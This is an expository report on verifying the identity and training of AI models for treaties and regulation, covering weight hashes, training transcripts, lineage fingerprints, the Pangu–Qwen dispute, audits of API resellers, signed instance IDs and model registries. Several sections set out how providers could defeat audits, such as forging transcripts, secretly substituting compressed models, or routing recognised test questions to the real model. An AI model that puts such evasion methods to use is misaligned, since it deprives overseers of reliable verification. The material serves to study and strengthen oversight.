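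A treaty would have to go further than the American bill, which covers only exports. China would want to know about the chips in Texas as well as those in Singapore, and it would be unlikely to accept Nvidia's servers as the means of verifying their locations. Each side could instead run its own trusted computers on the other's territory, but both would have to agree on where to put them, who guards them, and what happens when a chip stops responding.

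## Hashes and fingerprints as identifiers for model weights

Inspectors can check whether an owner has a particular chip by asking to see the one engraved with its number. Model weights don't need an engraved number because they are data in a file, and anyone who has the file can calculate a hash to identify them.

A model with one trillion 16-bit weights takes up about 2 terabytes. SHA-256 reduces the file to a 256-bit hash. At an assumed speed of 1 gigabyte a second, hashing takes a little over half an hour, which is negligible compared with the training time.

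| What happens to the file | Size afterwards | Hash | Behaviour of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies it exactly | 2 TB | Identical | Identical |
| One bit changes | 2 TB | Completely different | Almost always the same, as far as anyone can tell |
| The developer compresses the weights to 8 bits | 1 TB | Completely different | Usually very similar |
| The developer fine-tunes it lightly | 2 TB | Completely different | Often similar outside the subject of the fine-tuning |

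The hash also doesn't show how much the weights have changed. Changing one bit of the weights changes about half of the hash's 256 bits, which is about as many as differ between the hashes of two unrelated models. Even saving the same weights in another file format gives a new hash, so an agreement would have to specify exactly how developers write their weights to a file.

A good physical tag is hard to copy and hard to remove from the weapon it identifies. A hash is better than any tag in one respect, because nobody can attach the hash of one model to the weights of another. But every copy of the weights has the same valid hash, and the owner can change that hash by changing a single bit of the weights.

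Hashes could therefore help enforce a ban on unregistered weights, but not a limit on the number of copies. Shavit warns that the weights from an illegal training run could be "copied undetectably". Under a ban, if an inspector found weights with an unknown hash, the owner would have to explain them, much as with an untagged missile. But there would be many false alarms, because developers save new versions of their weights throughout training, and an unregistered file might just be a recent backup.

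### Committing to weights without showing them

A developer can hand over a hash of a model's weights while keeping the weights secret, which cryptographers call a commitment. If it does this on the day of a safety test, inspectors who examine the weights a year later can detect whether it has substituted a different model. Richard Garwin's table of warheads used the same method.

Each line of Garwin's table needed some random data because the other side could otherwise guess the contents. Nobody can guess a trillion secret weights, but many developers publish their weights, and anyone can hash a published model and look for a match. A government that wants to hide that its military model is an unmodified copy of a published one would have to add random data before hashing.

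A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets inspectors check one part of a file, whereas an ordinary hash can only be checked against the whole file. The developer divides the 2 terabytes into about a million blocks of 2 megabytes and hashes each block. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, which takes 20 rounds. The developer declares this last hash, called the root.

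To check a block, inspectors need the block itself and one neighbouring hash from each of the 20 rounds:

20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes.

Inspectors recompute the hashes along the path from the block to the root and compare the result with the declared root. If the two match, the block belongs to the declared file, and the inspectors have seen only a millionth of the model. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud suggest a hash tree for training data, so that a developer can show inspectors only the items they need.

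A hash tree would suit large models, whose weights are split across chips when they run. Inspectors could check that the part on one chip belongs to the declared model without receiving the rest. The developer would have to divide the weight file into blocks the same way it divides the model among its chips, and declare a new root hash if it changed that division.

A commitment shows that the developer had a particular file by a particular date. Somebody still has to examine the file to confirm that it contains model weights and not, for example, random numbers.

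### Snapshots and training transcripts

In Shavit's scheme, the trace that each chip logs is a hash of the weights in its memory. The chip's built-in software pauses the chip, copies the weights to the owner's storage, and records a hash of them that the owner can't alter. The timing is random because an owner who knew it in advance could briefly load harmless weights. When inspectors later collect the hash, the owner has to produce the stored weights that match it.

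These weights are only a fragment of the model, and they reveal nothing about how it was trained. The owner has to account for them with a training transcript, which contains the run's settings, the training data in order, and a series of checkpoints (full sets of weights saved during training). A fragment contains millions of weights or more, and Shavit thinks it would probably be very hard to find a second legitimate training history that produces exactly the same ones. If the transcript is authentic, inspectors can use it to learn how much compute the run used and what data went into it.

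To test a transcript, inspectors could repeat the whole training run, but that would take as much computation as the original. Shavit instead suggests repeating a few short stretches. Inspectors start from one checkpoint, train on the declared data and see whether they arrive at the next checkpoint. Hardware noise makes even an accurate repetition end at slightly different weights, so inspectors can't compare hashes and have to measure the distance between the two results. In a hypothetical case where the weights moved 100 units during the stretch and the repetition ends 2 units from the declared checkpoint, the error is 2% of the distance moved.

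The owner may not want inspectors to see its data or weights, so Shavit proposes using a small group of chips that both sides trust, disconnected from the outside world. The owner first hands over only hashes of the transcript. Later it loads the transcript itself onto these chips, which check it against the hashes, rerun the chosen segments and report whether the transcript passed.

A dishonest owner could falsify a transcript by claiming that the weights on the chip were a random starting point, not yet trained. It could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit would require every run to start from weights that a known program generates from a short seed number, so that inspectors can generate the same weights themselves. He also suggests having the chips record a hash of the planned data and settings before training begins, when the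 owner can't yet know what weights a later snapshot will contain.

It is still uncertain whether this would stop a government. Shavit wants a test that honest transcripts almost always pass and false ones almost always fail, even if the owner spends more on the forgery than on the original training. He defines this problem but doesn't solve it. Storing the records would also be a burden. A hundred checkpoints of the trillion-weight model would fill 200 terabytes, and owners would have to keep transcripts of small runs too, because inspectors can't tell from a fragment whether it came from a small run or a large one.

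### Proving what a model was trained on

In 2023, Choi and colleagues developed tests for part of this problem, the training data. They rely on the fact that a model predicts text slightly better if it has just trained on it. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, so they define memorisation of a text as

memorisation = average loss on unseen texts − loss on this text.

Memorisation of a text is the model's loss on unseen texts minus its loss on that text. If these losses are 3.50 and 3.46 (invented figures), memorisation is 0.04. Memorisation is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on the text, and then declines. Inspectors can therefore check whether the declared data produces a peak at the right checkpoint. A sample of 1% of the data is enough, and the new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

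The developer also has to shuffle its data in an order it can't choose freely. It hashes every item, combines the hashes with a random number, and hashes the result to get a seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later changes one item in the declared dataset, the seed changes, and the new order no longer matches the checkpoints. After training, it is therefore very difficult to invent a false dataset that leads to the same model.

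Choi and colleagues tried several kinds of cheating against these tests:

| What the developer does | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Joins the beginning of one training run to the end of another | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memorisation of the earlier data |
| Invents checkpoints to smooth out such a jump | No peak in memorisation where there should be one |
| Declares data it didn't use | Too many items with low memorisation, noticeable even when only 5% of the data was missing |
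| Secretly adds data | Weights that move too far during that stretch, for example with 50% more data of the same kind or 5% of a different kind |

They ran these experiments on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, and also studied memorisation in published models with up to one billion weights. Memorisation became clearer as the models got larger, which is encouraging, but the largest was a thousand times smaller than the trillion-weight example.

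The tests miss small additions to the data, which could be enough to give a model a hidden function. This doesn't matter much for a cap on training compute, since a little extra data hardly changes the total. A more serious gap is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. The data doesn't exist until training is under way, so the developer can't fix its order in advance. Developers of frontier models now use a lot of reinforcement learning, and a treaty would have to count the compute it takes.

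The method also assumes that inspectors are allowed to see the data and the weights. A company might accept this from its own regulator, but a government is unlikely to accept it from a rival. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer might hand over only hashes and keep the full data on a secure cluster, but they leave confidentiality to later work. They also don't claim their tests would catch new kinds of cheating.

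### Fingerprints that show ancestry

Training transcripts only help if the developer kept them. Often a verifier has only two models and a suspicion that one came from the other. Model fingerprints are meant to test for this lineage, meaning whether someone made one model by modifying another, so they should still match after changes that give a file a new hash.

Voluntary records of model lineage are poor. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Developers can name a model's parent there, but they don't have to, and nobody checks what they enter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60% of the models have no documented parent.

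The most direct fingerprinting method compares weights. A common measure treats each model's weights as one long list of numbers and calculates how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The result is 1 for the same direction and about 0 for unrelated models. Fine-tuning usually changes the direction very little. Bin Adil and Aamir measured 0.998 between Mistral-7B and a copy compressed to about 4 bits per weight, and 0.003 between Mistral-7B and an unrelated model of the same shape.

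Other fingerprints compare models' answers or their internal activity when they process the same text. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing a request. The paper reports high accuracy in a test of 76 derived models after compression, fine-tuning and merging (combining the weights of several models). The fingerprint is vulnerable to attacks that break a model's safety training, and regulators would particularly want to recognise a model altered in this way.

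Comparing weights or internal activity requires access to the model. *EverTracer* (2025) points out that such access is unrealistic when the model is available only as an online service. Methods that send specially constructed prompts can work on such a service, but they often fail after small changes to the prompt. Tests of what commercial providers actually serve face the same difficulty.

A developer can also plant a mark in its own model, for example by training it to give a fixed answer to a secret phrase. *KinGuard* (2026) instead trains a model on special texts and later measures how well a suspect model continues them. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tests whether planted marks survive merging the model with another in proportions from 10% to 90%.

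Planted marks are useful to a company that wants to prove someone stole its model. Under a treaty, a government that wants to hide a model's origin has no reason to plant one. It would also be unlikely to let a rival plant a secret mark, because a secret phrase that triggers a fixed answer is a kind of back door. Fetter and Thomas Garwin's undisclosed features in missile tags raised a similar objection, but an owner could take some of those tags apart.

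### How reliable the lineage tests are

A high similarity score for two related models is useful only if unrelated models rarely get one. Bin Adil and Aamir, two independent researchers, tested their tool for both missed matches and false matches. For a model with 7 billion weights, the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of the 15-gigabyte file, always from the same positions. It combines four measures of similarity into a probability and reports a match at 90% or more.

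The tool compared 13 models whose parents were documented against eight possible parents and picked the right one every time. The 13 included ordinary fine-tunes, models with extensive further training on code, and one descended from a series of merges. The tool also reported no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The lowest probability it gave a true parent was 94%, and the highest it gave an unrelated model was 66%.

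This is a very good result on a small test. With no errors in 107 comparisons, the true rate of false matches could still be as high as 2.8% at 95% confidence, because

0.972^107 ≈ 0.05.

By the same calculation, the tool could miss up to about 21% of true parents. Both figures come from treating the comparisons as independent, but the same few models appear in many of them, so the real uncertainty is larger. In a registry of 10,000 models, even a 1% false-match rate would give each new model about 100 false parents.

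The tool reported no match for two further models outside the scored test. One was a model whose developers had expanded it from 32 layers to 48. The other was a compressed copy in a format the tool couldn't fully read, though it ranked the right parent first. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) also found that weight comparisons gave clearly lower scores for some heavily fine-tuned models. Similarity scores from its own fingerprint stayed close to 1 for every fine-tuned model it tested.

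Merged models have several parents, which matters for a cap that counts the compute of all of a model's ancestors. Most merging methods add up the parents' weights in fixed proportions, at least approximately:

merged model ≈ a × parent A + b × parent B + c × parent C, with a + b + c = 1.

Bin Adil and Aamir estimate each parent's share of a merged model by finding the values that fit best. For one merged model, the published recipe was 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and they recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The method works only if the true parents are among the candidates. When a true parent was missing from the list, it attributed 44% of the merged model to a grandparent. A treaty registry would therefore need a fingerprint of every declared model. The fingerprints would be easy to store, at about 1.5 megabytes each, but someone would have to calculate them from weights that governments may want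 to keep secret.

Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's outputs. The new model can acquire many of the old one's abilities without copying any of its weights. Developers who want to disguise a model's origin can also defeat some published fingerprinting methods.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025, the Chinese technology company Huawei published the model Pangu Pro MoE. A few days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper claiming that Huawei had built it from Qwen2.5-14B, a model by its Chinese competitor Alibaba. According to the paper, Huawei had used "upcycling", in which a developer turns an ordinary model into one with many specialised parts, called experts, and trains it further.

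*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple method for comparing the weights of two language models. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains four tables of weights that control which parts of a text it draws on. For each table, Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation, which measures how widely the weights are spread. Plotting it from the first layer to the last gives one curve for each kind of table. They rescaled the curves so that only their shape mattered, then calculated the correlation between the two models' curves.

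The four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also gave closely matching curves for models with a known parent, including one Alibaba had made by upcycling. The upcycled model was the most relevant check because it showed that the pattern can survive the kind of conversion Huawei was accused of.

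Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, the lab said it had followed the licences of any open-source code it used, but didn't say which open models it had drawn on. Alibaba didn't immediately comment. Reuters could neither contact HonestAGI nor find out who was behind it.

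The correlation is a good reason to investigate, but Yoon and colleagues claim more than their evidence supports. Each curve has only a few dozen points, and neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so two curves can match fairly well by chance. Correlations within the Qwen family went up to 0.9. If that figure came from two models that Alibaba had trained separately, 0.927 is much less remarkable. The paper gives no rate of false matches. It also accuses Huawei of fabricating technical documentation and says its main developers probably knew, neither of which a comparison of weights can show.

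In the SS-25 dispute, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a 5 percent threshold but had no shared measurements. Here, both models were public, so anyone could measure them, but nobody had agreed on how similar two models must be for one to count as a copy. Bin Adil and Aamir report that the analysis was later taken offline and that no neutral party could rerun it.

Huawei could have made its denial much easier to check by depositing hashes of its checkpoints with a third party during training. It could then have revealed the early checkpoints and shown that the model had started from random weights. A deposit made after the accusation would have been much less convincing.

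### An ID made from hashed weights

*AI Identification* (2026), by three researchers at American universities, proposes giving every stable version of a model an official ID based on its weights. The developer first hashes the weights, then hashes the result together with a code for the company:

H = SHA-256(weights)

AI-ID = SHA-256(company code followed by H).

A second, readable ID lists the country, company, model family, version and date, followed by four characters from the hash and two to catch typing errors. Both IDs go into a ledger that lets authorities add entries but not change old ones. Each entry also shows whether the model has passed or failed its tests, has not yet been assessed, or has been retired.

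The ledger would help prove that a developer registered a hash by a certain date. Two rival governments might value this, since neither would trust the other to keep the only list. But they could get much of the benefit by exchanging signed lists of hashes and each keeping a copy. The proposal doesn't require a public blockchain.

Its main weakness is the check that a running system matches its ID. The system is supposed to supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The strongest proof would recompute the hash from the weights, but the paper estimates that current tools have a practical limit of about 10 to 50 million weights. The trillion-weight model has at least 20,000 times as many. The paper therefore says the proof won't recompute the full hash, but its formulas require the proof to do so.

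If the system proves only that it has H, the check is nearly worthless, because H is only 32 bytes long and a server could store it while running any other model. The hash would be genuine but attached to the wrong model, just as the stickers put genuine serial numbers on the dummy servers.

The rules for updates have a similar problem. A developer may keep the old ID if the new file shares enough byte sequences with the registered one. The authorities would set the threshold. But any change to the weights changes the hash, so the updated model would fail a check against the old hash. Shared bytes are also a poor guide to what the authorities would want to know, because compression changes most of the file but little of the behaviour, while a small fine-tune could remove a model's safeguards. The paper acknowledges that the measure doesn't capture behaviour or safety.

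*AI Identification* includes no experiments and assumes that developers and regulators cooperate in good faith. If they don't, it says, regulators might need to visit sites. On such a visit, inspectors could read the weights from the declared chips' memory and recompute the hash on equipment both sides trust, without a zero-knowledge proof.

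## Commercial model names and the systems behind them

Inspectors with access to a weights file can hash it, but customers, researchers and most regulators have only a product name. They send a request containing the name, such as claude-fable-5, to a company's server and receive text. The company that sells the product chooses the name, which is a designation like RS-12M. It also decides what the name refers to and can change this without telling anyone.

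### One model with two names, and one name for two models

On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with some of the safeguards lifted. The two products should have the same weights hash, so a registry of weights would list them as a single entry, even though they appear separately on the price list.

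Fable 5's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the answer, and Anthropic tells the user. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the same arrangement. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. "Fable 5" therefore refers to two sets of weights and a rule for choosing between them. An evaluator who asks it about viruses is mostly testing Opus 4.8, not the model that answers logic puzzles.

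Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would keep the cyber safeguards but drop those for biology and chemistry. In its announcement, Anthropic calls this version Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another, so it is unclear whether a rule about "Mythos 5" would have covered it. The later US order suspending access avoided this problem by naming both products.

Meta used the name Llama 4 Maverick for two different models. When it released Maverick's weights in April 2025, it advertised a score that put Maverick second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The score belonged to a version tuned for conversation, which Meta's announcement called an "experimental chat version", but many readers thought it belonged to the model they could download. LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked about thirty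 places lower. Nobody outside Meta could compare the two files because Meta had published only one.

### One model with two scores

A name and a hash together still don't determine how capable a system is. *ARC-AGI-3* is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's model under two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

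| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

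Many news reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage did the same. The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

If an agreement put special conditions on any model that scored above 80%, Astra would be above or below the threshold depending on how it was tested. The INF Treaty had to specify that a missile's range meant its range in the standard design mode. A limit on measured capability would similarly need to specify the harness and the reasoning effort. ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies, but the higher score is probably more relevant for judging danger, because users can also use the provider's features.

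A developer can also drop a model's name but keep the model. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Cancelling a release doesn't delete the weights, so a developer can keep using a shelved model internally, or train it further and sell the result under another name. A registry compiled from product lists would miss the shelved model.

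### Testing which model an interface serves

An outsider can learn something about the model behind an interface by asking the same question many times and studying the spread of answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this into a statistical test that compares answers from the interface with answers from a trusted copy of the model, such as published weights running on the auditor's own machine. The main version uses 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and about ten answers to each prompt.

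Language models choose their words partly at random, so even two honest sets of answers will differ. The question is whether answers from different sets differ more than answers from the same set. To measure this, Gao and colleagues line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions where they match. They then calculate

distance = average matches within set A + average matches within set B − 2 × average matches between A and B.

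Suppose two answers from the same set match in 12 positions on average, but answers from different sets match in only 9 (invented figures). The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To test whether chance could explain this, the auditor can pool the answers, split them at random into two new sets, and recalculate the distance. If only 5 of 1,000 of these splits give a distance of 6 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

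In simulations with a 5% false alarm rate, the test detected compressed or watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4% across the kinds of alteration. A watermark here is a hidden statistical pattern in the wording that shows where a text came from. The test was much less likely to detect a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It always detected when a different model had written the answers, except for pairs within the Llama family, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

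Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a single model offered by a single provider, in the summer of 2024. The endpoints covered nine companies and four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision.

The search company Perplexity failed every test. In one case, its version of a small Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5, another company's model, did. Perplexity's sample answers varied less than they should have, so the cause could be a different randomness setting rather than a substituted model. The test detects a difference in behaviour but can't determine its cause. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded that company. The paper discloses this, and its code and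 data are public, so others can check the result.

This test needs a trusted reference. Published weights provide one for an open model, but for a closed model the only reference is usually the developer's own official service. An auditor can therefore catch a reseller that swaps in a different model, but not a developer that does the same. The auditor can still save the official service's answers and compare them with later ones to detect changes in the system behind the name.

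### Resellers that sell one model as another

Mismatches between names and models may be more common among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developers don't offer them. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three popular services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test based on their answers, and three more deviated substantially from the official model.

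On a benchmark of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. A researcher who measured the model's safety through one of these resellers might have published results about a different model. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it, and that three resellers chosen partly for their popularity don't represent all seventeen resellers.

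*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that is much simpler to run. The auditor asks a model to pick a letter, number or colour from a short list. Even when asked to choose at random, models have strong preferences that differ between models. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source.

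For example, suppose a model's official service picks blue 600 times in 1,000, green 300 times and red 100 times, while a reseller's version picks blue 20 times in 50, green 20 times and red 10 times. If the two were the same model, we would expect about 29.5 blue, 15.2 green and 5.2 red from the reseller. A chi-squared test puts the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance at about 0.009.

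The auditor then combines the five probabilities, p, by averaging

tan[π × (½ − p)]

over the questions. This quantity is zero for p = 0.5 and grows very large as p approaches zero. If the other four questions all give p = 0.5, the average is about 34 / 5 = 6.8, which converts back to a combined probability of 0.047. That is just below the usual 5% threshold, so one revealing question is enough to flag the reseller even if the other four reveal nothing. This is useful because nobody knows in advance which question will separate two particular models.

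Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 mostly current models, with one model in each pair posing as the other. For each of the four models with detailed results, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of these models cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents. These success rates aren't directly comparable with the 77.4% reported by Gao and colleagues, because none of the 240 pairs consisted of a model and a compressed copy of itself, which is harder to detect.

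The main problem is false alarms. When Miao and colleagues added a moderate instruction, such as answering in lowercase, the real DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of its audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more stable, passing at least 69% under minor changes. A reseller that adds a harmless instruction of its own could therefore appear to be cheating. The test could also mistake two systems for one, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would presumably give the same spread of answers if asked to pick a colour.

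### Providers that expect an audit

A provider that knows about these tests can work around them. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined several ways of doing so:

| Test | How a provider could defeat it |
|---|---|
| Ask the model what it is | Add a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" |
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's style | Serve a compressed copy; the classifiers did no better than guessing |
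| Run a well-known benchmark | Recognise the questions and send only those to the real model |
| Compare the spread of answers | Use the substitute for only some of the requests |

For the last row, they repeated Gao and colleagues' test on models compressed to 8 bits. When the compressed model supplied only a fifth of the answers, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would have flagged an honest one. Such a provider saves less money, since it runs the full model for the other four fifths.

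Collecting more answers helps an auditor detect a provider that sends only some requests to a substitute model. Miao and colleagues estimate the substitute's share by finding the mixture of two known models that best fits the answers. For an even mixture, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and under 2 points with 500. These results came from simulations with stored answers, which assumed that the provider mixed at a constant rate. A provider that recognised the five questions could answer them all with the right model, so an auditor would do better with questions that look like ordinary traffic, and would have to keep changing them.

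The penalty for a reseller is losing customers. A government with a military reason to misreport a model would have much more to gain and would have the resources to build a good filter for audit questions. Under a treaty, tests through the public interface are probably best used as a low-effort first check to decide where inspectors should ask for more access.

### Checking answers against committed weights

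Inspectors with access to the declared weights can run a stronger test. They load the weights, check them against the hash the developer deposited, and sample answers that real users received. The model then calculates how likely it was to write each token (a word or part of a word) in an answer, given the text before it. If a different model wrote the answer, some tokens will be surprisingly unlikely. This check is faster than generating the answer again because the model can process the whole text in one pass.

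Inspectors can't count on reproducing a model's answer exactly, even with the randomness turned off. In that setting the model always picks the most likely next token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. But when Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services offering two small open models, and ran the same models themselves with the same settings, the outputs never matched exactly.

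The cause is probably rounding. A computer that keeps three digits calculates 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Chips add up huge numbers of values to produce each piece of text, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling. The resulting errors are tiny, but if two words are almost equally likely, an error can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may be different.

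Scoring an existing answer avoids this divergence, since the inspectors calculate the probability of each piece of text from the recorded words before it. These probabilities still vary slightly. Cai and colleagues found differences between two types of Nvidia chip and between software packages, sometimes from the first few words. Inspectors therefore have to allow some tolerance to avoid accusing honest developers, as they do when they rerun part of a training transcript, but too much would let a compressed copy pass. Cai and colleagues consider these probabilities the strongest evidence that software alone can provide, but not accurate enough to be conclusive.

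A treaty could reduce the noise by requiring developers to record which chip and software produced each answer, so that inspectors could repeat the calculation on the same equipment. It would also have to ensure that the sampled answers were ones users had received, because a developer that chose which answers to hand over could run the declared model only for those.

Zero-knowledge proofs are also far too slow for this task. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model.

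Cai and colleagues see more promise in hardware. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read or alter. The chip can attest to which software and weights are inside. In their test with a small Llama model on one H100, running the model in this environment reduced output by about 3% when the chip served 64 requests at once and by 15% when it served one. Those losses are small enough for commercial use if the result holds for models that need many chips.

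Users would also need a published hash to compare with the chip's statement. The doubts about trusting the chip's maker, and about a government that owns the chips, also apply here.

### IDs for running instances

Anyone can imitate a name string, so the IDs that Chan and colleagues propose for running instances depend on signatures. The deployer, the company that runs the system for users, would issue each new instance an ID with two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. A fine-tuned system would get a new system identifier linked to the old one.

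The ID would link to past incidents, the system's documentation and the IDs of related instances. If a user told one instance to start a thousand others, each trying to influence a different person, an investigator could follow the links back to the first.

An ID that never changed would be as easy to copy as a name. To prevent this, the deployer signs each output together with the ID. The signature has to cover the whole message, because if it covered only the ID and the closing bracket of a payment order, an attacker could change the amount without invalidating it. Recipients would check the deployer's key with a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for who owns a key, as browsers do with secure websites.

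Signed answers would solve much of the reseller problem, because a reseller can't produce OpenAI's signature on an answer from another company's model. The signature would have to cover the question too, or the reseller could reuse old answers. Any edit to a signed answer, even correcting a comma, makes the signature invalid. Chan and colleagues think the method suits requests from one program to another better than text that people edit.

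A signature doesn't stop the deployer itself from cheating. If OpenAI signs an answer as coming from GPT-6 Astra, the recipient knows only that OpenAI makes this claim. As with Russia's serial numbers, inspectors would need other evidence to check the claim, such as recalculating the answer with the declared weights.

People who run a model on their own machines have no deployer to issue IDs. Chan and colleagues suggest that the software they use could request IDs from a certificate authority, which might accept requests only from approved software. A government running a model in its own data centre would be in the same position and could use software that never requests an ID.

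Later standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks online for a user, have so far focused on identifying who is responsible for an agent. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, published in 2025, an agent presents a card with its name, provider and skills, and the provider can sign the card. Web Bot Auth, a set of proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force, lets automated visitors sign their requests to websites. Both make it harder to impersonate another company's agent, but neither requires the agent to identify the weights it runs on, and an operator can switch models without changing its signing key.

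### Stable names and dated versions

Providers have good reasons to change a system while keeping its name. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers too cautious at launch and planned to relax them as the classifiers improved. Because the name stays the same, customers get fewer mistaken refusals without editing their programs. If somebody finds a way around the safeguards, Anthropic can close the gap for every customer at once. A rule that froze the whole system under each name would leave the gap open until the company registered a new name.

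When one version of a model gets too many requests, a provider may also send some of them to a less busy version. Cai and colleagues accept that this can be well-intentioned. Customers may reasonably object to not being told. Of the nine companies that Gao and colleagues tested, only two disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Miao and colleagues suggest that a provider could name its fallback model in advance, and auditors could then estimate how often it was used.

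Dated version names partly solve this problem. Chan and colleagues, for instance, refer to the 9 April 2024 version of GPT-4. Customers can use the undated name to get the latest improvements, or the dated name to get repeatable results for as long as the developer offers that version. Incident reports are also more useful if they name the dated version, since other versions may not have the same fault.

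But the developer still assigns the date, and outsiders have to trust that the weights haven't changed since. A version's documentation can also be out of date. Chan and colleagues noted in April 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, its main safety document for the model. And a model's date may not cover the classifiers and hidden instructions around it.

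Developers could make dated names easier to check by publishing a hash of the weights with each name and giving the safeguards a separate version number. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would then have the same hash but different safeguard numbers. The biologists' version would have a third safeguard number, whichever of the two names Anthropic used for it.

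## Legal registers of models and developers

The owner of a commercial name decides what it covers. A law can limit that choice by requiring companies to enter their models in an official register, describe them and report changes. How much an inspector could learn from the register depends on what companies have to enter, who issues the identifier, which changes require a new entry, and whether anyone checks the entry against the system it describes.

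### A registry that would make unregistered models illegal

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, July 2023) proposed that governments require developers to register large generative models. The threshold would combine size and capabilities, and would be set near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, which had been released four months earlier. Developers would confidentially report a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not have to hand over the weights or the data files.

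Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal. A bank could ask its supplier for evidence of registration, so officials would not have to find every unregistered model themselves. Fetter and Garwin's missile tags were meant to work the same way.

But a bank can't examine a model as an inspector examines a missile, and the proposal doesn't specify an identifier or a way to check that a service runs the registered model. The bank would have only a product name and the supplier's assurance. If the supplier were like some of the unofficial resellers that Zhang and colleagues tested, the bank could be using an unregistered model and have no way of knowing.

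Dishonest developers might also choose not to register. Hadfield and colleagues expect that most developers who comply will mean no harm. They see this as an advantage, because evading such a simple requirement gives the police a reason to look more closely at a developer. This works only if somebody notices the unregistered model, and a military laboratory that trains one for its own use has no customers who might ask for proof of registration.

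Hadfield and colleagues present registration as a light requirement that need not come with others. However, the penalties for a deceptive disclosure include de-registration, and nobody may use a de-registered model. An official who can de-register a model can therefore ban it. It may be good for a government to have that power, but it is close to licensing, and opponents of licensing would have reason to object.

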